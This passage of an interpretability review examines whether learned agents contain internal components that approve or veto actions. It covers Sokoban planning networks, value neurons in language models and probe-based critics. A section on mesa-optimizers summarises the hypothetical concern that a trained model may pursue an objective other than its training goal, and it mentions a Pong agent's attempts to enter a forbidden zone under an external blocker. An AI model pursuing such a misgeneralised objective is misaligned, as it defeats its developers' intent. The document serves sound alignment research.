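These tests require a way to see the proposed actions. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, the Blocker was outside the agent, so they could count how often the agent tried to enter the forbidden zone. Inside a single network, the researcher needs a second probe, with its own controls, to read the candidate action. Bush and colleagues used probes to read plans from their Sokoban network. A reasoning model may write out its candidate answers as text.

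Evidence for a veto is incomplete unless it shows which actions the agent proposed before the veto. When Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature from their CoinRun agent, failures caused by buzzsaws were almost the only ones that increased. That effect is as selective as a veto would require, but nobody knows whether the intact agent proposed jumping into buzzsaws and then stopped itself, or never considered it.

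To tell a veto from a ranking, the researcher can limit the proposer to bad actions and see whether the agent still carries one out.

### Steering and patching

Ablation removes whatever the units were doing. Steering instead pushes their activations in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + k·d

Here h is the list of activations, d is usually the direction that a probe associates with higher value, and k sets the strength of the intervention. If the units act as a judge, making the corner push look better should lead them to approve it, and making a good move look worse should lead them to veto it. The effect should grow with k. As a control, the researcher adds random directions of the same length and directions from probes for unrelated quantities.

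Strong steering can make a network behave in ways it never would by itself. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can change the decision, but doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. The direction may also affect the choice of move directly, rather than a judgement about the move. If steering makes the agent go right even on boards where the questionable move is to the left, the researcher has found a signal for "right" rather than a judgement.

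In *patching*, the researcher copies activations from one run into another. For example, two boards might differ only in a corner square, which is a target on the first board and an ordinary square on the second. Pushing the box into that corner is a good move on the first board but makes the second unsolvable. The researcher runs the agent on the second board, but replaces the activations of the suspected judging component with those from the first.

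Say the agent pushes with a probability of 0.92 on the good board and 0.02 on the bad one, and the patch raises the second figure to 0.74. The patch has then restored this fraction of the difference:

(0.74 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.8

These figures are invented, but the calculation is a common way to report the result. Patching the same number of random units should restore far less. The patch should also leave the proposed action on the bad board unchanged, since otherwise it may have worked by changing the proposal rather than its approval. Patching in the other direction should block the push on the good board.

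An advantage of patching over ablation is that the researcher can copy the "approve" activation from the run on the good board without knowing beforehand what it is. But the patched units may carry other information about the target square, so the test should include pairs of boards that make the push good or bad for different reasons.

### Reading the weights

Once the researcher knows which units matter, they can follow their connections to the action. If a unit connects directly to the logit for "right", its contribution is its activation times the connection's weight. With an activation of 4 and a weight of −3, it lowers the logit by 12, which multiplies the odds of going right by e⁻¹², or about 0.000006. With an activation of 0.5, it lowers the logit by 1.5 and multiplies the odds by about 0.22. The same connection can therefore block a move almost completely or only make it less likely,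 depending on how active the unit is.

The unit's incoming connections also matter. A judge has to receive information about the proposed move, so some path should run to the unit from those that encode the proposal. Without such a path, the unit can't be responding to the proposal, though it may still suppress a move on certain boards.

Weights show which influences are possible, but not which ones occur. A large weight has no effect if the unit feeding it always outputs zero, and when several layers separate the judge from the action output, the effects of thousands of paths may add up or cancel out. The researcher should compare the judge's connections with those of random units in the same layer, and then cut the path from the judge to the action output. If that path carries the veto, the agent should start taking the blocked actions while the judge's activations stay the same.

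### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no judging component may only mean that the method is weak. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested their between-session comparison on simulated neurons whose activity followed an action value, and it identified only 29% of them. They therefore don't claim that the striatum lacks action-value neurons.

A linear probe can also miss information that the network holds. Suppose a move is bad when exactly one of two units is active, and good when both or neither are. If all four combinations are equally common, neither unit correlates with the quality of the move, and no weighted sum of the two can predict it. A more flexible probe could predict it, but such a probe could also work out more of the answer itself from the raw board, so the control on raw input becomes more important.

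Ablation can miss a judge that has a duplicate. If the agent in the invented example had two independent judges, each blocking nine in ten bad actions, it would carry out a bad action in 0.3% of cases. Removing one judge would raise this to 3%, which the researcher might dismiss as minor damage. Removing both would raise it to 30%.

A judge may also rarely block anything during the test. If the proposer has learned to avoid actions the judge would veto, and proposes a bad one only once in 1,000 decisions, removing the judge will let through about one bad action in a 1,000-decision test. The researcher would have to insert bad proposals to see a clear effect.

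The best way to check a search for a judging component is to build a judge into a similar network and see how often the search finds it. Suppose the researcher initially gives a judge a 50% chance of existing, and the search never reports one that isn't there. If the search finds built-in judges 95% of the time, failing to find one lowers that probability to about 5%. If it finds them only 29% of the time, the probability falls to about 42%.

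## A Sokoban network that drops its own bad plans

The Sokoban network has no search program and no shield, so any component that approves or vetoes its actions must have been learned in training. Bush and colleagues used probes to read plans out of one network of this kind and then changed its behaviour by steering. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the connections that build and erase plans in another, separately trained network.

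### The network and its training

Both networks use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM design DRC(3,3), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each pass through the layers is called a *tick*.

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so it works like a map. The three layers have 96 channels. A layer updates each square using the values at that square and its eight neighbours, and it applies the same small grid of weights, or *kernel*, to every square. Information therefore travels only one square per layer, apart from a rough summary of the whole board.

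The training was model-free, meaning the networks were given no simulator of the game and no procedure for looking ahead. Bush and colleagues' network trained for 250 million steps and the second for 2 billion. The second network lost 0.1 points per step instead of 0.01, but the other rewards were the same.

The second network solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels and 42.8% of hard ones. If it has to stand still for the first six steps, these figures rise to 81.3% and 49.7%. Nothing on the board changes while it waits, so the gain must come from the extra computation.

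### Plans that a probe can read

Bush and colleagues looked separately for evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them and is guided by them.

To find the agent's plans, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square.

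The probes' scores are F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a probe finds every case of an answer and never gives that answer wrongly. In the second layer, the box-push probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. Probes given only the raw contents of the square scored 0.31 for "right" and 0 for the other directions. Adding the eight neighbouring squares raised those scores only to between 0.40 and 0.42. The network therefore stores information about its future pushes that a linear probe can't get from the nearby squares.

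The researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes began as fragments at both ends that grew towards each other, and several routes often formed at once. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over successive ticks.

To test whether the plans guide the agent, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the stored numbers for squares along the short route, and added its direction for the long route's first move to the stored numbers for the square where that route begins. They counted a success if the agent then solved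 the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent takes long path | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the real ones, and most of their success rates varied widely between sets. The real vectors worked better in every layer, so the stored plans influence what the agent does.

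The "never" signal also seems to keep the agent off a square. When Bush and colleagues left it out, the success rate fell much more for the agent's path than for the box routes. They suggest that the network plans the two differently, relying more on avoiding squares when it plans the agent's path.

### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from watching the arrows change in levels they designed by hand. In one level, the first plan pushes a box down into a corridor, the shortest way to a target. But the box would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappear and new ones mark a longer route.

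In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target, but one of the boxes can reach only that target. The plan for the other box then switches to a different target.

These examples matter because the first plan is possible but bad, like the push into the corner. But the researchers show only five examples of each kind and don't report how often the network keeps a bad plan. When they removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the network's plan switched to it in only three of the five examples shown.

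A behavioural test gives firmer evidence. It uses levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to stand still for three steps first to do so. One would expect this if a plan has to grow back from the far end before it can conflict with the push.

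Bush and colleagues then tried steering the agent instead of giving it extra time, on 200 similar levels that it never solved without help. To the stored numbers at the corridor's entrance, they added the direction for the agent stepping into the corridor. This often made the agent move the first box out of the way and solve the level.

The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, steering the agent's path worked well, but steering the box's route worked no better than using a random vector. In the third layer, steering the box's route was much more effective than steering the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or between the second and third. Such a detector would be the best candidate for a component that approves or vetoes actions from its own location in the network. However, they infer it from a pattern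 of success rates and have not identified the connections that would detect the conflicts.

### How a route grows and disappears

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, hold intended moves. Twenty are for pushing a box in a particular direction, ten are for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. If a "box right" channel is strongly active on a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. A chain of such squares forms a route.

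Some path channels mainly cover the next ten steps, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. The long-term channel stores the later push until the first is done, and then the later push moves to a short-term channel.

Routes start near boxes and targets, and *extension kernels* lengthen them. In a "box right" channel, one kernel spreads activation to the square on the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Another spreads it to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation to the channel for a different direction, which makes the route turn. Because these kernels are weaker, a route tends to continue straight until a wall or target stops it by adding negative activation.

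The extension kernels also spread negative activation. If a route runs into a wall, the negative activation there weakens the previous square, then the one before that, back along the route. So the network can erase a route with the same connections that built it.

The researchers traced this on a large level where a route grew backwards from the target and came to a fork. It first followed a branch that went straight up, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. Negative activation spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the fork, so the other branch could grow until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive, the first branch survived and the network's final plan went through that wall.

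The researchers repeated the test on 512 levels, looking for moments when the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They explain the lower figure by saying that negative activation in short-term channels also helps with choosing between routes and avoiding deadlocks. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without those cases.

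The network uses a *winner-takes-all* mechanism to choose between two open routes for a box. If the routes start in different directions, the box's square is active in two channels, such as "box down" and "box right". In the short-term channels, the activation for each direction strengthens itself and weakens the activations for the others.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each update multiplies a channel's activation by 1.5 and then subtracts the other channel's previous activation, with a minimum of zero. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.4 and 0.15 after one update. After the next, they are 0.45 and 0, so an initial lead of 0.1 has eliminated the other route.

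Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route quickly suppressed the other. When they set the kernels connecting "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active. The weights had developed this winner-takes-all pattern after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

### Removing and steering the channels

To find out which channels carry plans from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored activations of a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with a blank memory. This keeps short-term computation but removes anything the network computed from earlier boards.

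The paper reports that this cut the solve rate by 57.6% for the path channels. The drop seems to be relative rather than in percentage points, since the paper describes its results as percentage drops compared with the original network. It also reports a "100%" drop for other ablations that left no levels solved, and a network that starts at 76.6% can't fall by 100 percentage points. The last column below is calculated from that starting rate.

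| Channels without their memory | Number | Relative drop | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | about 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | about 45% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | about 69% |

The most informative comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, because both ablations removed the same number. The path channels matter more than the other group for plans that last. But the ablation can't show whether a separate component evaluates plans, because it removes the proposed routes along with any evaluation of them.

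The researchers also changed activations to make the agent take a different action. On 10,000 recorded steps, this worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels and 53.2% with the agent-movement channels. The second figure is lower partly because those channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included all steps.

Steering with probes from earlier work on this network was less effective, with 82.5% for box movements and only 20.7% for agent movements. This is likely because the probes are trained only to predict moves, so they also use channels that correlate with a move but don't influence it.

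Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most of the networks had the winner-takes-all pattern, according to the paper. This suggests that the structure was not specific to one training run, but the researchers compared channels and weights without repeating the pruning tests.

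It also provides little evidence about other designs, because a network that stores numbers for every square is well suited to representing routes on a board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without this kind of memory, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Do the activations estimate value?

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path-channel activations to a value function, because their strength determines which routes the network keeps or drops. Each activation belongs to a square and a direction of movement, so the closest match would be the action-value function Q(s,a).

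But the activations don't account for the length of a route, although the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. The researchers gave the network two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, even though the agent would lose 0.6 points on the six extra pushes.

The network chose the longer route because that route reached the target with stronger activation. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short of the target and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It usually picks short routes because they take less time to connect, so it can appear to be counting steps.

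An estimate of return should have favoured the shorter route. The activations instead matched the network's choice, much like the policy neurons that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warned could be mistaken for value neurons. This evidence comes from one level with an artificial starting state, and a Q-function can also be wrong. Still, the activations seem to show how well a route is connecting, which is useful for choosing a plan but much cruder than Q(s,a).

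The network also has an ordinary critic, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. This would make sense, because a longer remaining plan means more penalties before the final bonus. A researcher could test this conjecture by activating extra squares that aren't part of any route and checking whether the value estimate falls.

If the conjecture is right, the network uses its information about route length only to compute the critic's output, which doesn't affect the agent's moves, and not to choose the route.

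### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim to have found a *mesa-optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced this term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

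A training procedure is an optimizer, because it searches for network weights that do well on the training objective. Most things that serve a purpose aren't optimizers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, which might learn to reach red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it would skilfully navigate to red objects rather than the doors.

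There is good evidence that the Sokoban network searches. It extends several routes, drops those that fail and settles on one that connects a box to a target. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, so that it couldn't act, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the plan later vanished.

The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate function that scores completed plans. The activations that make up a route also determine whether the network keeps it, and the network tends to keep the first route that connects, without comparing the returns of completed routes. A process can find a route without representing the destination as a goal, as water does when it spreads through a maze and reaches the exit.

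A defender could answer that connecting boxes to targets is the objective, and that the activations represent it. Taufeeque and colleagues do compare this learned goal with the training reward, and call its lack of a step penalty a harmless difference. But counting the rules for building routes as an explicit objective would make the definition much less demanding.

The network's choices also don't always fit a clear objective. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the chosen plan in ways unrelated to which plan is best. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain this, and they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. The part they don't understand may contain an objective, but so far their evidence for a learned search is stronger than their evidence for a mesa-optimizer.

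Even if the label "mesa-optimizer" is correct, it does not show that the network has a separate judge. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running an optimization process, not a smaller agent inside it.

### The four tests

The network seems to do several parts of a judge's job in different places:

| Part | Rates candidate plans | Separable from the proposer | Used at decision time | Can block a plan |
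|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative signal at a wall | No, only marks an obstacle | Largely | Yes | Yes, once it spreads |
| Path-channel activations | Roughly, by how well a route connects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winner-takes-all kernels | Only compare activations | Partly | Yes | No, they favour the stronger plan |

Pruning is the mechanism closest to a veto, because it weakens a route that runs into a wall even if the network has found no better one. The winner-takes-all mechanism also eliminates routes, but only when a stronger alternative exists, so it works more like a ranking.

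In the wall experiment, the researchers changed the signal at the wall, and the network produced the same route as before but no longer erased it. The signal they changed only marks an obstacle, even though one would expect the same result from removing a judge. The path channels determine whether the whole route survives, and they also hold the route, so an engineer can't remove them to stop the evaluation without changing the plans.

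The kernels that carry the veto have the same problem, because they also build the routes. On boards much larger than those used in training, routes fade before they connect. After Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.2, the network could solve some of these levels. But when they used a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer drop it to try another route.

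Pruning also explains only some of the bad plans that the network avoids. The push into the corner is a legal move, unlike a route through a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues mention heuristics for preventing such deadlocks, but the mechanism they traced in detail deals with routes that run into obstacles. The corridor examples from Bush and colleagues suggest that the network can also drop plans that are possible but harmful, though how it recognises them is still unclear.

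## Neurons that predict success in language models trained by reinforcement learning

In the Sokoban network, the activations that determine the choice of route seem to track how well a route connects, a crude substitute for value. Researchers have found activations in language models that predict value itself.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can be treated as an agent. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. For maths problems, the reward usually comes only at the end, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a discount, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there.

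Researchers can estimate this value by having the model finish the same partial solution many times. If the model has set up the right equation and 60 of 100 continuations end correctly, the value is about 0.6. If it then drops a minus sign and only 15 of 100 continuations end correctly, the value falls to about 0.15. The dropped sign resembles the push into the corner, except that the model can still correct it.

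### Why a policy might contain value

One reason to look for value inside a policy comes from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy in this setting, called soft-optimal, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), which leads to this identity:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

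Here, Q and V include the future bonuses. V(s) is τ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/τ) over all actions. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.7, and τ is 0.1. V(s) is then about 0.913, and the two tokens have probabilities of 88% and 12%.

Xu and Yuksekgonul use this argument to motivate the idea that a capable policy may contain information about value, but they stress that it is not a proof. A real language model learns mostly by predicting text, and its probabilities are not guaranteed to be soft-optimal.

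Even a soft-optimal policy's token probabilities at one step depend only on the difference between Q and V. If the two tokens had Q-values of 0.4 and 0.2, V(s) would be about 0.413, but the probabilities would still be 88% and 12%. A model could therefore choose well between tokens without representing whether it is likely to solve the problem.

### Finding the value neurons

Xu and Yuksekgonul use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained a probe to predict value from all the coordinates of one layer. The probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer of up to 1,024 units and a single output.

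They trained the probe with *temporal-difference learning*, which works much like the Q-learning update. It reduces the gap between each prediction and the next, and between the last prediction and the actual reward. This is meant to discourage the probe from relying on features of the question that stay the same throughout the solution, as it could if it were trained only to match the final reward.

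However, the main test uses the prediction the probe makes from the question alone, before the model has written anything. The researchers score it by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem the model goes on to solve gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one it fails. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

To find out how many coordinates the probe needs, they ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC stayed roughly the same even when they removed 99%. The remaining 1%, which would be 40 coordinates in a layer of 4,000, are the value neurons.

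This makes sense in principle, because value is a single number and a few coordinates could hold it. A network could also spread that number over all its coordinates. The pruning result shows that a few coordinates are enough for the prediction, but not that the other 99% lack the same information. A probe trained only on those might do just as well.

The predictions are also only modestly accurate. The table gives average AUCs for four models on two benchmarks, MATH500 (maths problems) and ARC (science questions).

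| Predictor of success before the answer begins | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest first token | 0.48 |

The comparison slightly favored the value neurons, because the researchers used the pruning level that gave the best AUC. Even so, question length predicted success nearly as well, and for the smallest model it did better on both benchmarks. Much of the probe's signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. The last row shows that the probability of the first token did not predict success, which is consistent with the point about the identity.

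On another set of maths problems, the probe's AUC at the end of the answer was mostly above 0.8 in four models. At that point the probe can use the whole solution, but there are no steps left to block.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created these neurons. Xu and Yuksekgonul compared Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with two models that other teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. If each layer had 40 value neurons, the original model would share about 18 per layer with each of the later models, while two random sets of 40 would share fewer than one on average. Text prediction could produce such neurons if, for example, careful solutions tend to continue differently from muddled ones.

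### Neurons that track changes in value

Xu and Yuksekgonul also searched for neurons that respond when the chance of success changes. They call these *dopamine neurons*, after brain cells whose firing reflects the difference between expected and actual reward, though they intend only an analogy.

They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from every paragraph break. If 3 of 10 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the paragraph changes the value by about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these changes from each paragraph's average hidden state. As with value, about 1% of the coordinates predicted nearly as well as all of them.

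One coordinate in the fifth layer rose sharply when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake. The researchers show this in four solutions, but the average results are weaker. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.28 across all layers when only changes larger than 0.3 were counted, and fell to 0.15 with a cutoff of 0.1.

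The probe is still useful for choosing between paragraphs. In a guided search, the model wrote four candidates for each paragraph, and a program kept the one the probe scored highest. Across three models, this method solved an average of 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when the program picked candidates at random and 67.3% when it used the model's own estimate of the probability that each candidate was correct.

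In the search, the model writes the paragraphs and the researchers' program discards three out of four, much as a critic ranks actions sampled from an actor. In ordinary use, the model writes one paragraph and continues from it, without that program. The dopamine neurons respond to a paragraph only as the model writes it, so they can't have approved it beforehand. They could still influence what comes next, including whether the model goes back and checks its work.

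### Reading value from the actor during training

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal states to train it. GRPO needs many answers per question to get an accurate group average, so each round of training covers fewer questions. Choi and colleagues show that having fewer questions makes the updates noisier. Their method needs only two answers per question.

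The method, called POISE, uses a linear probe to estimate value, meaning the model's expected reward on a question, and retrains the probe as the model changes. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's input is 5,123 numbers, which consist of the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the question, the same average for the last ten tokens of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens.

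POISE predicts each answer's baseline from the other answer's internal states, so the baseline doesn't depend on the answer being scored. If the probe used an answer's own states and predicted 0.95 for a good answer and 0.1 for a bad one, subtracting these predictions would remove most of the difference in reward that the model should learn from. Suppose the first answer is correct, with a reward of 1, and the second is wrong, with a reward of 0. If the probe predicts 0.7 from the second answer's states, the first answer's advantage is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it predicts 0.6 from the first answer's states, the second answer's advantage is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

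Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the model, using four models and five datasets covering maths, coding, tool use and instruction following. They calculated the actual value as the average result of eight answers to each question.

| Result | Probe on the actor's states | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with actual value, Qwen3-4B on one maths dataset | 0.87 | 0.68 |
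| Average error on the same dataset | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Range of correlations over all 20 combinations | 0.56 to 0.87 | 0.06 to 0.75 |
| Combinations with the higher correlation | 18 | 2 |
| Combinations with the lower average error | 16 | 4 |

The comparison favours the probe because this critic receives only the question, while the probe also receives information from a generated answer. Both learned from 4,096 examples, which may be too few for a critic with billions of parameters. In full training runs on six kinds of task, the gap between POISE and PPO, whose critic also receives the partial answer, was small. Their average benchmark scores were 58.1 and 57.2 for one model, and 49.9 and 49.3 for another.

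The probe worked almost equally well on nearly every layer tested. With Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.81 using the first layer and at most 0.83 using any other. Part of this stability must come from the uncertainty measures, which were the same in every case. Still, the results give no sign that evaluation happens in one place in the network.

These results establish that a model's internal states contain a good estimate of its chance of success on a question, but not that the model uses this estimate when it answers. The probe is outside the model, and the trained model can run without it, just as an actor can run without its critic.

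The probe also learns to predict the average reward of *other* answers to the same question, so it isn't trained to detect whether the current answer is correct. If a question has a value of 0.6, the ideal prediction is 0.6 for both correct and wrong solutions. A component that gave every candidate the same score could not choose which to approve or veto.

### Removing the value neurons

Xu and Yuksekgonul tested whether a model depends on its value neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. They used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, which normally solves 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. For comparison, they removed the same number of other neurons, including random ones and ones chosen by Wanda, a method that estimates the importance of units from the size of weights and activations.

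| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Wanda's choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The effect is large, far larger than in any comparison. But the random neurons are a weak control, because a random 1% will usually miss the few coordinates a layer depends on most. The neurons chosen with Wanda are a better control, and in the third layer they alone caused a drop of 27 percentage points.

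Another control used neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token. Removing these neurons had no clear effect on accuracy, which averaged 76.4%, and they barely overlapped with the value neurons. Xu and Yuksekgonul take this as a sign that the value probe's reward-related training matters.

The result is odd, though, because the model solves problems entirely by predicting the next token. If the model can easily do without the neurons that the method picks out for next-token prediction, the method doesn't reliably find the neurons that the model uses for a given purpose. The value neurons may then matter for some reason other than the value information they carry.

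The researchers also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning, by removing the value neurons from the second layer:

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Maths problems | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

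Factual recall barely changed, so the ablation didn't simply destroy the model. However, this comparison was made in the second layer, where removing the neurons damaged maths least. Repeating it in the fifth layer, where maths accuracy fell to 1.2%, would be a harder test.

The difference could also come from the length of the answers. Suppose the ablation adds a 0.2% chance, at each token, of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. A 10-token answer would avoid such mistakes 98% of the time, but a 500-token solution would avoid them only 37% of the time. Accuracy would then drop much more on reasoning than on recall, even if the neurons had nothing to do with value. A fair comparison would use long answers that need little reasoning, such as reciting a well-known text.

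An appendix adds controls for coordinates already known to be unusual:

| What was removed from the second layer | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| Coordinates with extremely large activations | 76.0% | 91.6% |
| Coordinates linked to "super weights", on which models depend heavily | 74.6% | 91.2% |
| Coordinates that dominate measures of similarity | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Coordinates linked to tokens that attract unusual attention | 73.2% | 93.0% |
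| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% |

These controls cover only the second layer, where they make it less likely that the value neurons are just one of these known types.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers of a larger model. This shifted the peaks and dips of the dopamine neuron in the fifth layer, while removing a random 20% hardly affected them. The researchers see this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron form one system. But removing the value neurons may disrupt the model's processing in general, which could change almost any later signal. The test also followed only one dopamine neuron.

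Xu and Yuksekgonul report causal evidence in their abstract but call the results preliminary in the experiments section. They name two unresolved problems: a probe trained on a different set of generated answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have large activations.

The overlap matters because setting a coordinate to zero changes the hidden state more if the coordinate is usually 50 than if it is usually 0.5. Replacing each activation with its average, or with its value from another problem, would reduce this concern. The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

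### Would losing a veto look like this?

Even if the value neurons proved stable and essential, removing them would not show that they approve or veto steps, because two quite different roles could produce the same fall in accuracy.

Xu and Yuksekgonul found that removing the value neurons from the fifth layer reduced the share of problems the model solved from about 75% to about 1.2%. If each solution had 20 steps, all of which had to be right, a drop in accuracy per step from 98.6% to 80% would produce this result.

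One explanation is that the model always proposes a wrong step 20% of the time, and the value neurons block nearly all of these. Another is that the model normally proposes a wrong step only 1.4% of the time, and the ablation makes its proposals worse. The neurons might hold the numbers in the problem or keep track of which step comes next. Only the first explanation involves a separate component that vetoes steps, but both would produce the same final accuracy.

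The neurons' position makes the first explanation less likely, at least for a judge that acts before the model writes anything. The ablations were in layers 2 to 5, near the start of the network, while the last layer produces the model's choice of token. A judge in those early layers would need access to a candidate that the network had already formed. Such neurons more plausibly evaluate what the model has written so far.

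The value probe also predicts V(s), one number for the whole state. Adding a token produces a new state with its own value, so a program could compare tokens by adding each in turn and predicting the value of the resulting state, as the value-only chess players do with moves. There is no evidence that the model does this internally.

| What researchers found or built | Rates candidate steps | Separable from the proposer | Used at decision time | Can block a step |
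|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | No, only the state so far | Unknown | The neurons are, but perhaps not for their value information | No evidence |
| Dopamine neurons | Weakly, once the model has written the step | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence |
| Dopamine probe in a guided search | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an outside program | No, it ranks them |
| POISE probe | No, only the question | Yes | No | No |

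### An experiment that could show a veto

A better experiment would measure proposals and approvals separately. Researchers could give the model unfinished solutions that end in a correct or a wrong step, and count how often it builds on the step instead of rejecting it. They could also have the model write new steps from the same starting points, and count how many are wrong before any correction. They would then repeat both measurements with the value neurons disabled.

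| Condition (invented figures) | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | New steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| Neurons removed, if they were a judge | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Neurons removed, if the damage is general | 60% | 55% | 40% |

As with the invented agent earlier, only the loss of a judge should leave the share of wrong proposals unchanged.

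Patching would then test whether the value neurons carry the model's approval or rejection of a step. Suppose one copy of a solution contains "12 × 7 = 84" and another contains "12 × 7 = 74". Researchers could copy the value neurons' activations just after the result from the correct version into the wrong one. If the neurons carry approval, the model should accept 74 and calculate with it. If it calculates with 84 instead, the patch has copied the number rather than the approval. The reverse patch should make the model reject 84, and copying other neurons with equally large activations should have neither effect.

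As a related next step, Xu and Yuksekgonul propose steering the neurons and measuring the effect on the probe's predictions and on performance. This experiment would need the same separate counts, because a change in performance could again come from better or worse proposals.

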